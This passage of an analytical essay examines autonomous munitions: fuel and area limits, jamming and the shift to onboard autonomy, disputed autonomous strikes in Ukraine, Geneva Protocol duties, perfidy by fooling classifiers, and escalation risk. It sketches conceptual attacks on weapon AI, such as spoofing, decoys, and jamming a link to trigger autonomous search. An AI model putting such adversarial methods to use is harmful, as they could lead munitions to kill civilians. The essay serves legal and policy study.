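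This example also suggests, in reply to Scharre, that limits on a weapon's use can contain the damage without a person approving every attack. He accepts this for very simple weapons in controlled settings, but warns that operators find it harder to predict when complex weapons will fail. Amoroso and colleagues report that, for autonomous weapons that don't target people, the ICRC recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use.

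Such limits hold only if an opponent can't falsify whatever enforces them. Spoofing can defeat a boundary set in software, and deceiving the classifier can defeat a limit on target types. A fuel limit is more dependable. At 50 metres per second, with fuel for ten minutes, the munition can't travel more than 30 kilometres through the air, whatever signals it receives. But a circle with that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometres and may contain many villages, so fuel alone is a crude limit.

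The most dependable limit is probably to use the munition only where there are no civilians. In a town, even a small batch of munitions could kill many people before the first inspection.

### Jamming as a reason for autonomy

An operator can approve or recall an attack only if the radio link works, so opponents have a strong reason to jam it. Developers respond by giving weapons more autonomy. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. At 25 metres per second, that would take 20 seconds, so a person who chose the target would have done so shortly before impact. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian article, quotes an expert who describes greater autonomy, where the operator guides a drone to an area and it then searches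 for and identifies the target alone. In that case, it is possible that no person has ever seen the target. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could lead a drone to endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Onboard autonomy removes a weakness, because jamming can't cut a link that the drone doesn't use. If the drone has no radio receiver, attackers can't send it forged commands, but its operators can't recall it either.

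If a weapon switches from human approval to independent search when it loses its link to the operator, an opponent can jam the link to trigger the switch and then present a decoy that the operator would have recognised. A developer who tests jamming and decoys separately could miss this combined attack.

What the munition does after losing its link is therefore a safety decision:

- If it gives up, no wrongful attack follows, but anyone with a jammer can protect a tank.
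- If it searches alone, jamming no longer protects the tank, but the human check disappears where the enemy is most active.
- If it may only finish an attack on a vehicle the operator has already chosen, jamming can't save that vehicle or lead the munition to a new one. This seems the best compromise near civilians, although the tracking software could still confuse two vehicles that pass close together.

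Jamming doesn't always force this choice. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre, which keeps the operator in control without radio but restricts the drone's range and movement.

Armed forces may nevertheless decide that they can't wait for an operator. British defence officials are considering ending the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This reason concerns military advantage and leaves out the possibility that the same adversaries would exploit the lack of a human check.

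### Two disputed firsts in Ukraine

Two reports from 2026 describe drones that killed people with no operator in control during the final stage of the attack. Neither shows that anyone deceived a drone, and important parts of both are unconfirmed.

The first report, published in June, concerns a Ukrainian test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, whose company supplied the technology, told New Scientist that ten drones had searched a section of the front in "Terminator" mode, set to destroy whatever their recognition software found. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom summarises his account. The operators received no video and couldn't intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

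No recording of the attack exists, so the claim rests mainly on the account of a manufacturer that has a product to promote. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed two months later. Even if the account is true, an inspection afterward couldn't easily reveal whether the drones had ignored civilians or wounded soldiers, or simply not encountered any.

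Kokhanovskyi said that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but is discussing with companies how to relax this rule. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that Ukrainian soldiers were still saying in October that people decide whether to attack. But according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, a former defence minister said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The soldiers may have been describing normal practice and the former minister an exception.

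Meduza focuses on a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, which killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone was fully autonomous because it had no antenna for an operator's signals, the drones in its group transmitted nothing, and it carried a small Nvidia computer with stored pictures of the terrain. They also said its code showed which objects it could recognise. These are good reasons to believe nobody was steering it at the end. However, the evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage journalists photographed came from other drones.

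It's less clear what the software decided. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station to find propane tanks. It apparently failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded there. If the station counts as the target, a person chose it and the weapon might be only semi-autonomous under the US definition, but if the tanks do, the software chose them.

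In either case, the deaths are a poor example of a deceived classifier, because the reported failure was in steering. They also show the limits of the fail-safe argument. An operator watching the video might have prevented the collision, but the people who sent an armed drone to a petrol station had already accepted a serious danger to civilians.

### The attacker's duty to check

The main treaty on these questions is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not a party but accepts some of the same rules as customary law.

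Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or protected. States generally understand "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

The duty therefore requires care but not a correct result. If a commander checks thoroughly and an exceptionally good disguise still leads the munition to an ambulance, the mistake alone doesn't prove a violation. But a commander can't rely on the classifier's output alone when better information is within reach. The article doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each attack, and states disagree about how much human control the law requires. The duty to stop an attack is the hardest to reconcile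 with a munition that nobody can recall, because nobody can act on new information after launch.

Known weaknesses make the commander's duty more demanding. Suppose a red team has reported that the munition attacks half-covered ambulances. A commander who has read the report and knows that the enemy is covering ambulances can foresee the result, and must consider using another weapon, attacking in another place or not attacking. If the developer kept the report secret, the commander may have done everything feasible with the available information, and the failure may have been the developer's decision to withhold it. A state can't safely avoid the problem by not looking for weaknesses, because Article 36 obliges it to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances.

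Responsibility can still be hard to assign. In Homeland Security Newswire, Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad considers a weapon that misidentifies a civilian vehicle after learning from battlefield data. She writes that blame could fall on the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model, or the authority that certified it. Each may have known only part of what went wrong. War crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, so there may be nobody to convict even when the state is responsible for a breach. A dated record of who received which test results would make individual responsibility easier to assign.

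### Ruses, perfidy and induced attacks

The side that deceives the weapon also has duties, but Article 37 permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Covering a tank with a net or placing an inflatable howitzer in a field is therefore lawful, even if it makes a munition miss.

Perfidy, a different kind of deception, means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. The treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Soldiers who approach in an ambulance and then open fire commit perfidy. Painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry merely to get it past the munition may not meet the definition, but it still breaks a separate rule against misusing the emblem.

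The case is harder when a tank carries a pattern that makes the munition's classifier label it an ambulance, although any person would recognise a tank. The crew displays no red cross, and no person believes that the tank is protected. One can argue that this is merely camouflage, because perfidy requires a human belief. One can also argue that the software applies the commander's decision to spare ambulances, and that the crew is exploiting that decision. The purpose of the rule favours the second view, because if enemies often abuse the label "ambulance", developers will have a reason to give it less weight, and real ambulances will lose protection. But the treaty's drafters didn't have classifiers in mind, and the question remains open.

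An opponent who makes a real ambulance look like a target isn't committing perfidy, because the deception invites an attack instead of restraint, but it may be much worse. In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2024), legal scholar Jonathan Kwik asks when someone who uses a countermeasure against military AI takes on the duties of an attacker. This is difficult to answer because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and the person who alters the ambulance may only have painted it. Kwik proposes a test based on foreseeable harm to determine when responsibility should transfer to the person who used the countermeasure.

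Such a test would probably separate three cases from earlier in the analysis:

- Someone who alters an ambulance so that the munition will attack it foresees and wants the harm. This is the clearest case for treating the deceiver as an attacker.
- A crew that disguises its tank may have no idea that the munition will turn to an ambulance instead. If the crew has seen this happen several times, the answer may change.
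- A unit that spoofs navigation signals to protect a port may not know where the drones will go. It can foresee more if its signals repeatedly send them towards the same town.

The test is attractive because it bases responsibility on what people could expect rather than on whose warhead exploded. It would be less useful where neither side knows how the software will react. It could also discourage a defender from using a harmless-looking countermeasure, so its effect depends heavily on how likely harm must be to count as foreseeable.

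Other duties apply even if the deceiver isn't an attacker. Those conducting military operations must take constant care to spare civilians, and defenders must, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Parking a decoy tank beside a hospital might breach both duties.

None of this releases the side that launched the munition from responsibility. Under Article 51, one side's violations don't cancel the other's obligations to civilians, so both sides can be responsible for the same strike. A commander who learns that the enemy is altering ambulances has to check more carefully and can't blame the enemy in advance for any deaths.

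### Escalation after an unexplained strike

If the munition kills soldiers from a neutral country, their government may have only hours to decide whether this was a malfunction, a deception by the other side or a deliberate attack. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, considers how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states in such crises.

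RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarizes findings from five scenarios. AI models can malfunction on their own, so it is hard to tell ordinary failures from deliberate attacks and to identify an attacker. Non-state groups with access to the same methods add to the possible suspects. This ambiguity can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. RAND also warns that where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems, an attack on one could accidentally affect the other and risk escalation.

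Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how often crises would develop that way. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* attributes less risk to AI itself. It finds that escalation will still depend more on effects on the ground, such as the choice of target and the number of casualties, than on whether a system uses AI. But it says that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception. The two studies are compatible because a government may react to the number of dead soldiers and still misjudge who caused their deaths.

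A simple calculation shows how easily it could do so. Suppose experience suggests that one wrongful strike in ten results from deception and the rest from faults. Investigators then find that someone was jamming signals nearby, which happens in 90 per cent of deceptions but also in half of the accidental cases, because jamming is common in war. The probability of deception rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

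so a fault is still the likelier explanation. A government that treats the jamming as proof will usually blame the wrong party.

RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, better exchange of information with allies, clear red lines, and channels for communicating with adversaries. These measures would help most if investigators had reliable records. Amoroso and colleagues support the "glass box" proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. Each weapon would securely record what its operators did in every engagement, and an international body could request the record if it suspected a breach.

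If a weapon's perception was manipulated, the record would also need to include the original camera and radar data, not just labels and coordinates. Sharing that data could reveal to an enemy how the sensors work, so a government might withhold the evidence that would show its strike was a mistake.
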